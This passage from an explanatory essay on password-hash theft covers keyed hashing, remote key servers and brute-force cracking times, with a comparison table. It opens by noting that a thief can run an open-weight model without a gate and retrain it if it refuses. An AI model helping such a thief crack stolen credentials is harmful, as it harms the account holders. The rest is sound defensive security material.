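A thief who wants an AI model's help can run an open-weight model in a harness without a gate, and can retrain the model if it refuses. A hosted model's access tiers still matter when that model is much better at the job than any model the thief could download, but it is uncertain how long such an advantage lasts. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI predicted that powerful cybersecurity abilities, useful for both attack and defence, would spread quickly, and said that helping defenders would become centrally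 important.

Even a large advantage from a better model would matter less for cracking password hashes than for finding new flaws. A good model might suggest likelier passwords, but the hashing runs on ordinary hardware at the same speed whichever model the thief uses.

By this argument, the company can use its checks at two points. Before the theft, database permissions or the helpdesk's rule about deleting password fields can prevent someone from copying the file. Afterwards, when the thief tries a recovered password on the company's login page, the page can require a second proof of identity or refuse every password that was in the file. But if Dana used the same password at a shop, the thief can try it there without the company knowing.

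### Keys that stay on a remote server

A possible reply is that owners can keep control of copied data by encrypting it and holding the key elsewhere, either on a remote server or inside attested hardware, which can prove to another computer which program it is running. A key server could release the key only to approved software on approved machines, or keep it and perform each decryption itself.

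Code-level checks can still protect an encrypted password vault after a thief copies it, as long as the thief doesn't also have the key. The thief has to ask the server to decrypt the vault, and that request passes through a check. The owner can refuse the request or shut down the server, even though the thief keeps the file.

This protection ends when someone decrypts the data and reveals the result. A password that an approved program has displayed can be photographed or written down, and revoking the key won't erase the copy. The server also has to deny access to people who shouldn't have it. KBC quotes the security consultant Christian Haschek on Binance as saying that hardware modules and similar measures protect assets only if "the machines and people that sign transactions are secure."

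Remote servers and attested hardware don't protect ordinary password hashes from a thief. Testing guesses requires no key that a server could withhold, and the thief can run the same hash function on any other computer.

NIST's additional hashing step uses a secret key. If that key stays in a hardware module, a thief who has copied the password hashes cannot test a guess without access to the module. The company has to add the step before the theft, because adding it later protects only the hashes on its own server and not the stolen copy.

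### How long guessing takes

For copied hashes without a secret key, the remaining protection is the amount of work each guess requires and the number of guesses needed. The calculation is a division:

`longest time = possible passwords ÷ guesses per second`

There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords of eight random lower-case letters. If the company used a fast hash function and the thief can test ten billion guesses a second, the thief can try them all in 21 seconds. If slow hashing reduces the speed to 1,000 guesses a second, the same search takes 6.6 years.

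If each hash took a quarter of a second, as in Whited's draft standard, the thief would still need the equivalent of 250 login servers working at once to make a thousand guesses a second. The table applies both speeds to other passwords.

| Password | Possibilities | Ten billion guesses a second | 1,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10,000 common passwords | 10,000 | A millionth of a second | 10 seconds |
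| 8 random lower-case letters | 2.09 × 10¹¹ | 21 seconds | 6.6 years |
| 12 random lower-case letters | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 110 days | 3 million years |
| 15 random lower-case letters | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 5,300 years | 53 billion years |

These are the times for trying every possible password on one account, and a thief needs half as long on average. More hardware shortens the search proportionally, so 1,000 times as much would cut 6.6 years to 2.4 days. The eight-letter password is therefore safe only if cracking it isn't worth that expense. With a salt, the thief must repeat the search for each of the 500 accounts.

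In this example, slow hashing makes each guess take ten million times as much work. Adding five random lower-case letters to a password has almost the same effect, since 26⁵ is about 11.9 million. A company can choose the hash function for all its staff at once, but it has to persuade each of them to choose a longer password.

Neither measure helps someone who picked a common password. Even at the slow speed, the thief can try all 10,000 common passwords against all 500 accounts in 83 minutes. The company would probably not have noticed the theft by then.

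For the stronger passwords, slow hashing gives the company time to respond. Suppose it discovers the theft after 30 days and makes everyone choose a new password. At 1,000 guesses a second, a thief who spent the whole month on Dana's account would have had about a 1.2% chance of finding an eight-letter random password. At ten billion guesses a second, the thief could have tried every eight-letter password on all 500 accounts in under three hours.
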